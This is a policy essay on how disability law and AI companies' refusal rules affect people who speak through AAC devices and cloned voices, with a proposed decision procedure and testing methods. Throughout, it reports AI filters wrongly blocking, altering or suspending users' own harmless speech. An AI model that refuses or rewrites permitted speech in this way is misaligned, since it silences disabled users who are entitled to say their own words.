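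### The UN convention

The United Nations adopted the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in 2006. It has about 190 parties, including the UK and the European Union. The United States signed it in 2009, but a Senate vote in 2012 fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to ratify it.

Article 2 defines communication to include "augmentative and alternative modes, means and formats", so it covers a speech device. Article 21 protects freedom of expression through any of these forms a person chooses. A cloned voice is arguably a chosen form of communication. If so, a company or government could not fully answer her complaint by saying that she can still use a robotic stock voice. Article 9 requires governments to make information and communications technology accessible.

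Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires governments to provide any support they need to use it. A bank should therefore not assume that a customer who gives instructions through a device is unable to manage her money. The UN committee that monitors the convention interprets Article 12 as ruling out guardianship, but several governments reject that interpretation.

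The convention binds governments, which are supposed to pass its duties on to companies. Article 9 requires governments to "ensure" that private services open to the public take accessibility into account. Article 21 is weaker because it requires only "urging" private companies to provide accessible services.

Szilvia Nyusti and Péter Takács, two Hungarians with severe visual impairments, could not use their bank's cash machines without help, although they paid the same fees as other customers. They lost in Hungary's courts, where the bank relied on its contract with them. In 2013 the UN committee found that Hungary had breached Article 9 by failing to make the private bank's machines accessible. It recommended changes and compensation but cannot enforce them.

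The suspended woman could not use the convention to sue the voice company. If she lived in Britain, which accepts individual complaints to the committee, she could complain about the government after trying the British courts. That could take years, and it would not restore her account in the meantime.

### Who must communicate effectively in the United States

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which also created the relay system, places separate duties on public bodies and on businesses. Under Title II, state and local government bodies, such as public hospitals, police forces and state schools, must communicate with disabled people as effectively as with others, and must give "primary consideration" to the method the person asks for. Under Title III, private businesses open to the public, such as shops, hotels and private hospitals, must also provide aids for effective communication,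 but they have more freedom to choose which ones. Neither group has to accept an undue burden or a fundamental change to its service.

These duties mostly concern how an organisation communicates with the disabled person. If a hospital gives a patient a tablet that masks the only word he knows for the part of his body that hurts, he has a good argument that the hospital is not communicating with him effectively. The voice company is in a different position, because the woman was using its service to talk to her carer rather than to the company.

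She would do better to rely on another part of Title III, which requires businesses to make reasonable changes to their policies for disabled customers. She could ask the company to have a person review any flagged message before suspending someone who uses the service to speak. The company might answer that moderation is essential to its business. In *PGA Tour v. Martin* (2001), the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about a rule that golfers must walk the course, holding that letting a disabled professional ride in a cart would not fundamentally alter the tournament. The decision helps her because the court considered the effect of an exception for one player, not just the general importance of the rule.

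However, she would first have to show that Title III covers a company that exists only online, and American courts disagree about this. In 2012 a federal court in Massachusetts allowed the National Association of the Deaf to pursue a claim over missing captions on Netflix's streaming service. In 2015 the federal appeals court for the western states rejected a similar claim against Netflix because the service had no connection to a physical place. The woman's chances might therefore depend on which state she sued in.

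The closest decided case went against the customer. Facebook disabled the account of Karen Beth Young, who has bipolar disorder, and she argued that its automated customer service failed people with mental disabilities. A federal court in California dismissed her claims in 2011. It held that Facebook was not a physical place, and so not a place of public accommodation under the ADA, and that Young had not shown intentional discrimination under California's civil rights law. The woman with the hoist lost her voice rather than a social network, but that difference affects only the harm she suffered, and the voice company is not a physical place either.

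The company could also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from many lawsuits over the content they carry or remove. Courts have used it to dismiss claims about suspended accounts. The woman could reply that her complaint is about discrimination, not a publisher's decision, but it is hard to predict whether a court would agree.

If she won, a judge could order the company to restore her account and pay her legal fees. Title III does not let individuals claim damages, though the Justice Department can seek them in cases it brings. Many online companies require American customers to settle disputes through arbitration, which may be one reason there are no reported cases like hers.

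### State schools and private companies

The First Amendment restricts only the government, so it applies to a public school that deletes words from a student's device but not to a private school or a voice company. In *Tinker v. Des Moines* (1969), the Supreme Court held that students keep their right to free speech at school, except for speech that would substantially disrupt school life or invade other people's rights. Later decisions let schools punish lewd speech at school events and control newspapers that students write for a class.

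A school could use those decisions to defend removing "piss off" from a device during lessons. It would have more trouble if this were the pupil's only device and she took it home, because she couldn't use it to say the phrase there either. In *Mahanoy Area School District v. B.L.* (2021), the Supreme Court held that schools have less power over what pupils say off campus. It sided with a teenager whose school had suspended her from the cheerleading squad for swearing about the squad on Snapchat at the weekend.

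These cases concern speech that schools punished or material that schools published. No reported decision seems to settle whether a school may remove words from a pupil's speech device. A school might argue that the vocabulary is teaching material, which it is entitled to choose. That argument is more convincing for words a teacher has not yet added than for words the pupil already uses.

The pupil can also rely on the ADA, which requires the school to communicate with her effectively. In *K.M. v. Tustin Unified School District* (2013), a federal appeals court held that a school could meet its duties under special education law and still violate the ADA. If a voice company suspended an account the school had supplied for her, the school would still owe her these duties and might have to find her another voice.

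In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment barred Colorado from forcing a website designer to create wedding websites expressing a message she opposed. A company that supplies a drafting tool could make a similar argument against a law requiring it to compose insults. The argument is much weaker for a tool that only voices the user's words, because the company composes nothing and governments have long required phone companies to carry conversations the companies might dislike.

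### Reasonable adjustments in Britain

The Equality Act 2010 would give the woman her best claim. It applies to anyone who provides a service to the public in Great Britain, "for payment or not", so she could still bring a claim if her licence were free. Unlike American courts, British courts do not have to decide whether a website is a place.

The Act requires a service provider to make reasonable adjustments when one of its practices puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage, meaning one that is more than minor or trivial. Providers have to think about disabled customers in advance, without waiting for a complaint. They do not have to change the basic nature of their service.

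The woman would need to identify the practice that harmed her, such as suspending an account as soon as a classifier flags a threat. She would then compare its effect on her with its effect on customers who are not disabled. If the company suspended an audiobook producer's account, the producer would lose a business tool for a few days but could still speak. The woman would then suggest adjustments, such as a human review before any suspension or continued access to the voice during an appeal. The court would weigh the cost and practicality of these adjustments against the harm they prevented.

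She could also claim "discrimination arising from disability", which happens when a company treats a disabled person badly because of something connected with their disability and cannot show that doing so was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. She would argue that the company saw her joke only because she has to type to speak. The company would answer that it suspended her because of the threat. Preventing threats is a legitimate aim, but the company might struggle to show that it was proportionate to suspend her before anyone had read the message in context. It would have a defence if it did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that she was disabled. A customer who had sent in medical evidence to get a free licence could easily defeat that defence.

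The Supreme Court applied this duty in *FirstGroup v. Paulley* (2017). Doug Paulley, a wheelchair user, could not board a bus because a mother with a pushchair would not leave the wheelchair space. The company's policy was that drivers should ask passengers to move but do nothing more if they refused. The court held that drivers should sometimes do more. But most of the judges refused him damages because he had not shown that a better policy would have got him onto that bus. To win damages, the woman would similarly need to show that a human reviewer would probably have recognised her joke.

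She would normally have six months to bring a claim in the county court, or in the sheriff court if she lived in Scotland. The court could order the company to restore her account and pay damages, including for injured feelings. A company based abroad might dispute the court's jurisdiction, and enforcing a judgment against it could be slow. Joyce Esser does not seem to have sued ElevenLabs over her ban.

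### What EU law covers

The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025. It is a directive, so each EU country enforces it through its own law. It covers a fixed list of products and services, including computers, smartphones, e-readers, phone and messaging services, consumer banking, e-books and online shops. Neither AAC software nor voice cloning is on the list.

The Act still affects AAC users indirectly. The tablets and phones that run their software have to work with assistive technology, and phone companies must offer real-time text, which sends each letter as the caller types it. A voice company that sells to consumers online must also make its shop accessible, unless it qualifies for the exemption for service companies with fewer than ten staff. The woman could therefore complain to a national regulator or court if she couldn't operate the sign-up page with her eyes.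 She probably couldn't use the Act to challenge her suspension, because it regulates how people reach and operate a service, and the company suspended her for what she said.

The EU's AI Act adds little protection for a disabled person who speaks through AI. Its strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, and its list of high-risk uses does not include synthetic voices for everyday conversation. An AI-driven brain implant might qualify as high-risk through the rules on medical devices. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

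Since February 2025, the Act has also forbidden AI that exploits a person's disability to distort her behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. This ban is aimed at manipulation, which a crude threat filter does not involve.

Most of the Act's transparency duties have applied since August 2026. Companies that generate synthetic audio must mark it so that software can detect it. Tools that do not substantially alter the user's input are exempt, but it is unclear whether this covers a voice that speaks typed text exactly. People who use AI to imitate a real person may have to disclose it, but the Act exempts personal, non-professional use. So the woman would not have to disclose her artificial voice when she spoke to her carer, though the rule might apply if she used her clone in a recorded presentation at work.

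Moulam hopes the AI Act will protect AAC users. She wants suppliers to keep an audit trail when an algorithm changes the data behind a device, and to keep checking that the device's language model still suits disabled people. The Act requires detailed records for high-risk systems, but it does not seem to require either measure for an ordinary AAC app.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, may be more useful to someone who has lost her account. It requires companies that store information for their users to give specific reasons when they suspend someone for breaking their terms. This may well cover a company that stores voice clones, though the company could argue that storage is incidental to generating speech. She could use the reasons to contest the decision, but they would not entitle her to get the voice back. She would need a national discrimination law for that, and these laws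 vary because the EU has never adopted a general ban on disability discrimination by companies that sell services.

### When a synthetic voice counts as a robocall

American telephone law creates a different problem, because it can treat ordinary calls made with a synthetic voice as robocalls. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024, soon after the fake Biden call in New Hampshire, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices are artificial under this law. The FCC was targeting fraud and mass calling, but a disabled person's cloned voice and the older synthetic voices on speech devices are also artificial.

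The Code of Federal Regulations' *Delivery restrictions*, in the version in force on 20 July 2026, has these consequences for someone who makes a personal call in a synthetic voice:

| Whom she calls | Does she need consent beforehand? |
|---|---|
| The emergency services, in an emergency | No |
| Someone's mobile phone | Yes |
| A patient's room in a hospital or a resident's room in a care home | Yes |
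| Someone's home landline | Not for the first three calls in any 30 days |

Friends who have given her their numbers have probably consented. Her risk is greater when somebody else passes on a number, or when she rings her mother's new room in a care home. Recipients can sue for $500 a call, so ten calls without consent could in theory cost her $5,000. There seems to be no reported case of anyone suing a disabled caller for this.

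The regulation forbids calls that use an autodialer "or" an artificial voice, and the FCC defines robocalls in the same way. The rule as written could therefore apply to disabled callers who use an artificial voice, even if nobody has enforced it against them. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) reads the law more narrowly. It states that a scam call in a cloned voice is not legally a robocall unless the caller also uses an autodialer, a machine that generates and dials numbers. On that reading, an AAC user who dials a number herself is not making a robocall.

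In August 2024, the FCC proposed to remove that risk. Its *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) would exempt calls that people with speech or hearing disabilities make with any technology that helps them communicate by phone. The callers would not need the other person's consent or have to begin with the identifying details that robocallers must give. The calls could not contain advertising or telemarketing.

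Callers would not have to prove that they were disabled. The FCC thought that requiring proof would be burdensome and invasive, and saw no grounds at that stage to expect abuse. It also rejected a limit on the number of calls, because disabled people would then have to count their calls each day. The FCC was less trusting of internet relay users in 2012, when, after years of fraud, it stopped unverified users from making non-emergency calls. Relay fraudsters got a free service and an anonymous go-between, while a scammer who falsely claimed this exemption would gain only a legal defence. Even so, the FCC asked whether scammers might abuse the exemption.

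The exemption also raised technical problems. The law allows the FCC to exempt calls to mobile phones only if the recipient does not pay for them, and a caller can't know whether a stranger's phone plan charges for incoming calls. The FCC asked whether such charges were still common enough to matter.

As an alternative, the FCC considered defining "artificial voice" to exclude assistive technology. That would be hard to reconcile with its earlier ruling that a call from a call centre still used a prerecorded voice when a live worker chose which clips to play. An AAC user who selects stored phrases is doing much the same thing, though for a very different reason.

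In the same document, the FCC asked about software that listens to calls and warns people about scams or AI voices. Google was testing a version that ran on the recipient's phone, and another developer was working on a way to certify that a voice came from a human. The FCC also asked whether such tools might block disabled people who use AI to speak. Even if the woman with the hoist found a voice company that never screened her words, a stranger's phone could still label her a fraud when she started speaking.

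More than two years later, the FCC does not appear to have adopted the exemption. The July 2026 regulation has exemptions for parcel companies, banks, healthcare providers and firms that handle prisoners' collect calls, but none for disabled callers. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a draft order for its meeting on 30 September, would make it easier for banks to send fraud alerts, but the order's summary includes no provision for people with speech disabilities.

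In October the FCC sought comments on a request from the Club for Growth, a conservative group, to let political groups use artificial voices in unsolicited calls to mobile phones before the midterm elections. The FCC could have ruled as soon as late October, within weeks of receiving the request (Swenson, 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*), but it is not clear whether it did.

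The 2024 proposal would protect the woman from being sued over her calls, but it would not help her recover a suspended voice. It covers only the caller and places no duty on the company that supplies the voice. If she used a relay operator instead, the operator would have to repeat her joke to the carer word for word.

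## How refusal rules should change

Because there is so little settled law, what a speech device can say depends largely on rules that AI companies write for themselves. Firms that make AAC software often rent a language model or a voice from one of these companies, so their users are subject to that company's rules even if they never deal with it directly.

### What the companies' rules allow

OpenAI has the rule closest to what AAC users need. In its *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells them to rework text that a user supplies, for example by translating, paraphrasing, formatting or correcting grammar, even when they would refuse to write the same thing from scratch. OpenAI reasons that someone who already has a text can do little extra harm with a reworked version, and that many other tools could make the same changes. In one example, a user wants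 to ask in German whether weed is legal and where to get it, and the model should simply translate the question. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list later changes but do not mention this rule, so it is probably still in force.

The rule does not cover much AAC drafting, because the model may not "create or infer missing parts" of content it would otherwise refuse. Suppose a woman wants to send her husband a sexually explicit message. The model could correct the grammar of a message she had typed in full. If she typed only the first letter of each word, it would have to infer the rest, so the rule gives the least help to people who type too slowly to write full messages.

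Swearing is easier to allow, because OpenAI ranks its instructions by authority and puts its advice against swearing at the lowest level, where the context or the user's history can override it. OpenAI also says the model should avoid gratuitous insults unless someone explicitly asks for them. An AAC company could therefore instruct the model to keep a user's swear words without breaking OpenAI's rules.

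The company would also have to tell the model what its output is for, since the model cannot otherwise determine whether anyone will hear it. When someone tells a chatbot "I want to shoot someone", OpenAI's preferred reply suggests talking to a trusted person or seeking professional support. An AAC app should not read that reply out as the user's own words. The app can also send the user's words as quoted text, which the model should treat as material to work on. This makes the model less likely to take "Shut up and leave me alone" as an order.

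The *Model Spec* covers only how the model behaves, so OpenAI may still block requests or monitor accounts by other means. OpenAI's models also do not always follow it. In the company's own tests, compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Those tests covered the whole document and used models that OpenAI has since replaced, so they do not measure how often a current model wrongly refuses to rework a user's text.

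The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. It has no written exception for text the user supplies. It forbids people to "depict or request" sex acts, which, read literally, could cover a patient who wants help telling her doctor that sex is painful, though Anthropic presumably does not intend that. Under the policy, a blocked output is not by itself a sign that the user broke the rules. This is sensible, because false positives might otherwise count against users.

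Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document called a constitution, which treats needless refusals as a real problem. It also distinguishes what Claude sincerely asserts from persuasive writing or role-play that a user requests. By the same logic, a sentence that Claude drafts for someone else to say is not Claude's own statement.

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans content that facilitates "the insulting of others". Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit is large enough, but an ordinary family insult, such as calling one's brother an idiot, is hard to fit under any of these.

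None of these rules seems to mention assistive communication. The help articles listed in Anthropic's *Safeguards* include one on policy exceptions and two on a programme for cybersecurity professionals, but no title refers to disabled people's speech. The cybersecurity programme gives approved users adjusted safeguards, and Anthropic runs a similar one for the life sciences, so it can clearly treat a known group differently.

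Some companies let app developers adjust the filters. Google's Gemini service has settings for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, every customer can change how severe a message must be to be blocked, but customers need approval to turn a filter off. In early 2025, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, only "managed customers" could apply, and nobody new could become one. In May 2026, Andy Bell wrote in the forum thread *Azure OpenAI API content filtering problems* that Microsoft had turned down his organisation's application for modified filters. On both services, the person speaking through an app can change only the settings that its developer makes available.

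### A decision procedure

A better set of rules would start from whose words the machine is handling:

1. Has the user chosen the exact words? If so, the device speaks, types or sends them unchanged.
2. If the model is drafting, does it add only wording, or also knowledge that could help someone do serious harm? The user's settings decide the wording. Dangerous knowledge meets the same refusals as it would in a chatbot.
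3. Is the result part of a live conversation? If the user is exporting recordings or calling large numbers of people, the company's usual limits apply.

The second step needs a test, such as whether the draft adds anything to what the user typed that would teach someone how to do harm. A model that turns "bloody hoist hurting" into a sentence adds grammar and perhaps the word "again", but one that fills in the missing temperature in a nerve agent recipe adds dangerous information. The measure of human contribution that Xie and colleagues proposed would not catch this, because a temperature is only a few bits of information.

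Some drafts contain no dangerous knowledge but involve more than a choice of wording, such as a racist joke written for a user who asked only for "something funny about the neighbours". A company can decline to write such drafts, provided it declines for everybody. OpenAI's models should roast a short, balding professor who asks for it, but should not help a pupil taunt a schoolmate for being gay. Wherever a company draws that line, users can choose through their settings among the things it is willing to write, and it should never remove a word that the user put in.

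Applied to each stage of a message, the procedure gives these rules:

| Stage | Rule | Who controls it | If something fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Offer likely words, including rude ones | The user | Mark the gap and let the user reveal the word |
| Dictation | Show the words the software recognised | The user | One command replaces the asterisks |
| Drafting | Keep the user's words and add no dangerous knowledge | The user for wording, the provider for knowledge | Show a private notice and offer to speak the typed words |
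| Voice | Speak finished text exactly | The user | Switch to a voice stored on the device |
| Account | Have a person review the case before any suspension | The provider, subject to appeal | Keep live speech working |

### Notices and backup voices

Without the notice, a user may waste several minutes rewording a sentence that failed for some other reason. She should be able to see the notice without the listener hearing it, and it should identify the word and the company that objected to it.

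According to WWDC Notes' *Explore prompt design and safety for on-device foundation models*, Apple advises developers to show an error when something the user asked for fails, but to ignore errors in features that act on their own. That works when a phone fails to suggest a reply. But word prediction also acts on its own, and an AAC user has to make extra selections each time a suggestion is missing. A small mark in the suggestion bar would be enough to show the error.

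Companies should also notify users of updates. Zisk and Niemeijer complain that companies have introduced AI features without telling users clearly or letting them opt out. They also point out that software that rearranges a symbol board disrupts the movements its user has learned, just as a human editor would, but the change may go unnoticed. A speech device should not start rewriting messages after an update unless its user has agreed.

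The backup voice resembles a safeguard in Anthropic's rules for machinery. If Claude controls equipment that could injure someone, such as a lift or a hoist, the equipment must stop or hold a safe state when the connection fails. Stopping may well be safe for a hoist, but a speech device that stops leaves its user unable to call for help, so its safe state is to keep speaking in whatever voice it has. It should switch to the backup voice automatically, because a user who has to find the right menu with her eyes could be silent for minutes. She could also store a few urgent phrases, such as "Stop, that hurts," in her own voice.

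### Suspensions and appeals

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. For the same months of 2025, *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) lists 690,000 banned accounts, 35,000 appeals and about 1,000 overturned bans. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to nearly 11%.

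These figures do not measure how often Anthropic bans people by mistake. Most banned users never appeal, many presumably because they know they broke the rules, and Anthropic also bans people for signing up from countries it does not serve. But an AAC user who lost her drafting tool would join a queue that grew by about 2,200 appeals a day. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* apologises for slower replies than usual.

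According to the same page, when a business builds an app on Claude, Anthropic bases its warnings on violations across the business's whole account. If an AAC company sends 1,000 people's messages through one account, their false positives add up, and a suspension would take the drafting tool away from all 1,000.

Counting violations also penalises people who talk a lot. Microsoft considers how often harmful content appears, as well as how severe it is, when it monitors Azure for abuse. At the same error rate, Casey Harrell's 412 sentences a day would trigger about 80 times as many false alarms as a chatbot user's five questions a day. A fairer system would measure each person's flags as a share of what they say.

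Joyce Esser would probably have kept her account if a human reviewer had asked her what she meant before suspending it. But reviewing every flag would be intrusive. If 7,000 people with cloned voices each spoke 100 sentences a day, and a classifier flagged one sentence in 1,000, reviewers would read 700 private remarks a day, nearly all of them harmless. It would be better not to screen live speech at all. A person would step in only if someone had complained about the account, or if it looked stolen or was making calls in bulk. The reviewer would read no more than the complaint required, and would ask the user before deciding.

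Users should be able to appeal by pressing one button, which sends the notice and the disputed message together. Any written argument should be optional. One working day seems a reasonable deadline for deciding an appeal about someone's voice, and live speech should continue in the meantime. But if there is good evidence that the clone copies somebody else without consent, the company should disable it at once, because delay would harm the person whose voice it is.

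Penalties should also fit the misuse. A company could stop a user from exporting recordings or making bulk calls while still letting her talk to people in the room. Ordinary bans are much broader. Anthropic forbids banned people from using anyone else's account and forbids others from giving them access. This makes bans harder to evade, but a carer would also break the rules by signing in on a banned disabled user's tablet so that the user could keep drafting.

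A user who loses her account needs to be able to take her voice elsewhere. Anthropic lets banned users log in to export their own data, though it may restrict what they can export, depending on the violation. A voice company should return at least the original recordings, so that the user can have her voice cloned again by a competitor. A working copy of the cloned voice would be more useful, but anyone who stole it could use it without the company's safeguards. Locking the copy to her device would reduce that risk.

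### Hard cases

The woman's joke about running her carer over with her wheelchair is an easy case under this procedure. The device speaks it because she chose the words and the carer is in the room.

A serious threat is harder to accept. If a man types "I'm going to burn your house down while you're asleep" to the neighbour at his door, and means it, the device should still say it. The neighbour then knows about the danger and who is behind it, and can call the police. Blocking the threat would leave the neighbour unwarned and the man just as angry. If the man asks a language model to make the threat more frightening, the model should refuse, as it would for anyone. Some threats do harm by being heard, and the device would let that harm happen. But a man who can speak can do the same harm, and nobody has found a way to screen his speech.

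When a patient uses the device to tell a nurse "I want to die", it should speak those words immediately and exactly. The nurse may be the person best placed to help, and can find out whether the patient is suicidal, in pain, or asking to stop a treatment, which a classifier can't. The device should not follow OpenAI's guidance for chatbots, which is to offer support and point people to a crisis line, because it would be giving the helpline number to the nurse. Expanding "want die" into "I'm feeling a bit low today" could be dangerous. The device might quietly offer the patient a list of people to contact, as long as the offer doesn't delay the patient's sentence and can be turned off. It should not alert the patient's family without the patient's prior agreement. Any such feature should keep working when the language model refuses to answer, unlike the distress check in *Improved Guardrails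 Error Handling*, which Apple's filter blocked. A chatbot asked for methods of suicide should still refuse as usual.

For a report of sexual abuse, the safest drafting tool may be one that doesn't block or alter what the user wants to say. Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies would treat the same report differently. Google's ban on sexual content gives pornography as its example, so a report should be allowed. Anthropic's ban on depicting sex acts has no written exception for victims. OpenAI forbids all sexual content about minors, even when the user supplies the text, but it permits non-graphic references to rape or abuse in a personal account. A police officer may need graphic detail, but if a 14-year-old typed keywords about what happened, the model could write a vague version or refuse.

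Her device should speak whatever she types or selects, and it should give her an obvious way to turn drafting off while she makes a statement. With drafting off, a defence lawyer can't later suggest that the AI supplied the details. She should decide whether the device keeps a record, since the abuser may have access to it.

A parent might reasonably keep swear words out of the suggestions and drafts a device offers a seven-year-old, but names for body parts, "stop" and the words for reporting abuse should stay visible whatever the parent prefers. The device should also speak anything the child spells out. Restrictions should loosen as the child grows up unless someone renews them. The child should be able to see what an adult has hidden, and a second adult, such as a therapist, should be able to restore it.

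In December 2025 OpenAI added principles telling its models to encourage users aged 13 to 17 to involve parents or other trusted adults when there is a serious risk. This is good advice from a chatbot, but a teenager using a speech device may already be talking to a trusted adult, and she may be talking about a parent. The software should therefore not add the advice to her message or forward the message to anyone else.

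Nothing in the procedure stops another person from typing on the device. If a son types an instruction to his mother's bank, the words look as fixed as any she chose herself. Identity checks before each sentence would be unbearable. A helper mode with a plainly different voice would let an honest carer read out a shopping list without seeming to speak for her. To guard against a dishonest helper, the bank should see her alone and ask her something he couldn't answer, as it would if he were whispering in her ear. The user could also set the device to require a code for banking, if she can manage the extra selections.

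A fraudster who calls a mother in her daughter's cloned voice chooses his own words but uses someone else's voice, so the remedies are the consent check, tracing and limits on bulk calling. A disabled user who commits fraud in her own cloned voice should face the same investigation as any other suspect. Once a reviewer has confirmed the misuse, the company could cut off her phone calls and exports but leave her able to speak to the people around her.

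Finally, an AAC user might ask for weapon instructions. If the user types "How do you make a nerve agent?" and presses "speak", the device should read the question aloud, and the listener can decide whether to answer. If the app sends the question to a language model instead, the model should refuse, because the answer would contain knowledge that the user did not supply. The model may translate the question but should not complete or correct a partial recipe. OpenAI's rule on reworking text already draws this distinction. Using an AAC app gives nobody easier access to dangerous information, and the app's maker can make this point when negotiating a contract with the AI company.

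### Impostors, paperwork and legal risk

People would gain very little under these rules by pretending to be disabled to escape the filters, though AI companies will worry that some will try. The system would read out text they had already written, which free software on most computers can do. The things they might really want, such as somebody else's voice, thousands of automated calls or a bomb recipe, would remain restricted. Companies therefore don't need to ask for proof of disability before voicing a person's exact words. Cloning a voice does require proof of consent, and a company may fairly ask for medical evidence before it gives the clone away free.

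Having to prove a disability is a burden even when the requirement is justified. A user may have to find a doctor, pay for a letter and fill in forms at a few words a minute. When American regulators stopped unverified people from using internet relay, new users who were disabled had to wait too. A voice company could avoid this delay by letting new users speak in live conversation straight away and holding back exports and bulk calls until it has checked their documents. Someone could still abuse the service before that check, but would gain little.

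Legal risk is the objection most likely to decide what companies do. A company might fear a lawsuit, or at least bad press, if its product voiced a threat before an attack. It has less reason to fear a claim from a user it silenced, since nobody seems to have brought one. Legislators could change that by protecting companies from liability for live speech they pass on unchanged and, in return, requiring them to pass it on. Relay operators already have a similar duty, but their service is publicly funded. A strict rule that offered companies nothing in return could leave users with fewer voices to choose from.

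There are three main ways to put the rules into practice. One is verified accounts, where the AI company records that a person uses its service to speak and applies different rules to her wherever she logs in. This suits cloned voices, because the company has to check consent anyway. But the company then holds a list of disabled people and their medical evidence, and it can still change its rules or shut down.

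Alternatively, the device maker can sign a contract with the AI company. The user then doesn't have to prove anything to the AI company, and the device maker can negotiate adjusted filters, separate counting of violations and a deadline for appeals. The device maker can also flag which messages to the model are for live speech. This arrangement depends on the device maker's bargaining power. Microsoft can turn down an organisation that asks for modified filters, so a small AAC company may be refused too.

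The remaining option is to run the models on the user's own device, so that no company receives the words. This offers the best protection for voicing, but less for drafting if the model belongs to someone else. A developer complained in *Foundation Models* that Apple's more powerful server model lacks the relaxed setting of its on-device model. The server model had refused to extract the name, year and depth of sunken warships from public web pages, including a destroyer deliberately sunk to make a reef. An app that moved from the phone to the server for better drafts could lose the relaxed setting. Even on the phone, an operating system update can change what the model refuses. The device maker can avoid this by choosing and storing the model itself, but that model will fall behind newer ones.

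These options can be combined so that no single company's decision could silence the user. A device could use a cloud voice clone when one is available, speak through a local voice whenever necessary, and draft text with a model rented under contract.

### How to test a service

An AAC user choosing between services currently has no way to compare their filters. A useful test would first measure how many harmless messages per thousand each service blocks. To say with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, a tester would have to send about 3,000 harmless messages and have none blocked. If the true rate were one in 1,000, there would be a 5% chance of all 3,000 getting through (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

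Messages used to test a filter should resemble what its users say. A test made up of requests like "Please pass the salt" would miss wrongful blocks, so testers need enough messages on pain, sex, death, disability and anger to report results for each topic separately. They also need to test each language. In 2025 a customer complained in *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering* that wrongful blocks were far more common in French. Frisch and colleagues suggest asking participants to write text they expect the software to handle poorly, which would be a good way to collect rude jokes and family nicknames.

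The time users lose to blocked messages matters more than the number of blocks, but an average can hide long delays. At 2 words a minute, retyping a ten-word message takes five minutes. If a service blocks one message in 1,000, the average loss is only 0.3 seconds a message, but the user may have lost those five minutes while a doctor was in the room. Testers should therefore report the longest delays alongside the average, and measure delays with people who use different input methods.

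To detect silent changes, testers should compare what the user chose with what came out. For voicing, the two texts should match exactly. Testers should have people listen to the audio, because a speech recogniser with its own profanity filter could hide the words they are looking for. For drafts, Frisch and colleagues propose using language models to judge whether the text keeps the user's meaning. That would allow for harmless rephrasing, but a lenient judge might accept "a little uncomfortable" as close enough to "hurting". Testers should also count how many of the user's words are missing from the draft.

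They would have to repeat all of this after updates. The developer who posted *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?* found out about new refusals when users complained. A customer posting as jaehyung1.lee asked Microsoft in 2026 for a history of changes after its filter began rating previously blocked text as less serious. That change made the filter more permissive, but the customer still had no way to predict its behaviour. With a public list of filter changes, AAC companies would not have to learn about them from their customers.

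Time to restore a voice should be measured as two separate times, how long the user is silent after a suspension or a lost connection and how long she waits for her own voice to return. A local backup should reduce the silence to a second or two. Testers could measure both times by asking the company to suspend a test account without warning its support staff. Companies could also publish the median and longest waits for real AAC users. Anthropic's totals for bans and appeals do not count disabled people separately or include waiting times.

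These numbers don't measure whether the result sounds like the person who chose it. Frisch and colleagues warn that a high typing speed can hide a loss of "authentic voice or autonomy". They suggest that users keep diaries, or review their own messages and rate how accurate each one was and how much control they had. They have not yet tested their proposals with AAC users. Recording every message could also distort the results. Tobias Weinberg stopped swearing and gossiping when he knew an app was logging him. The device could count blocks and delays without storing the text, and users could choose which messages, if any, to show a researcher.
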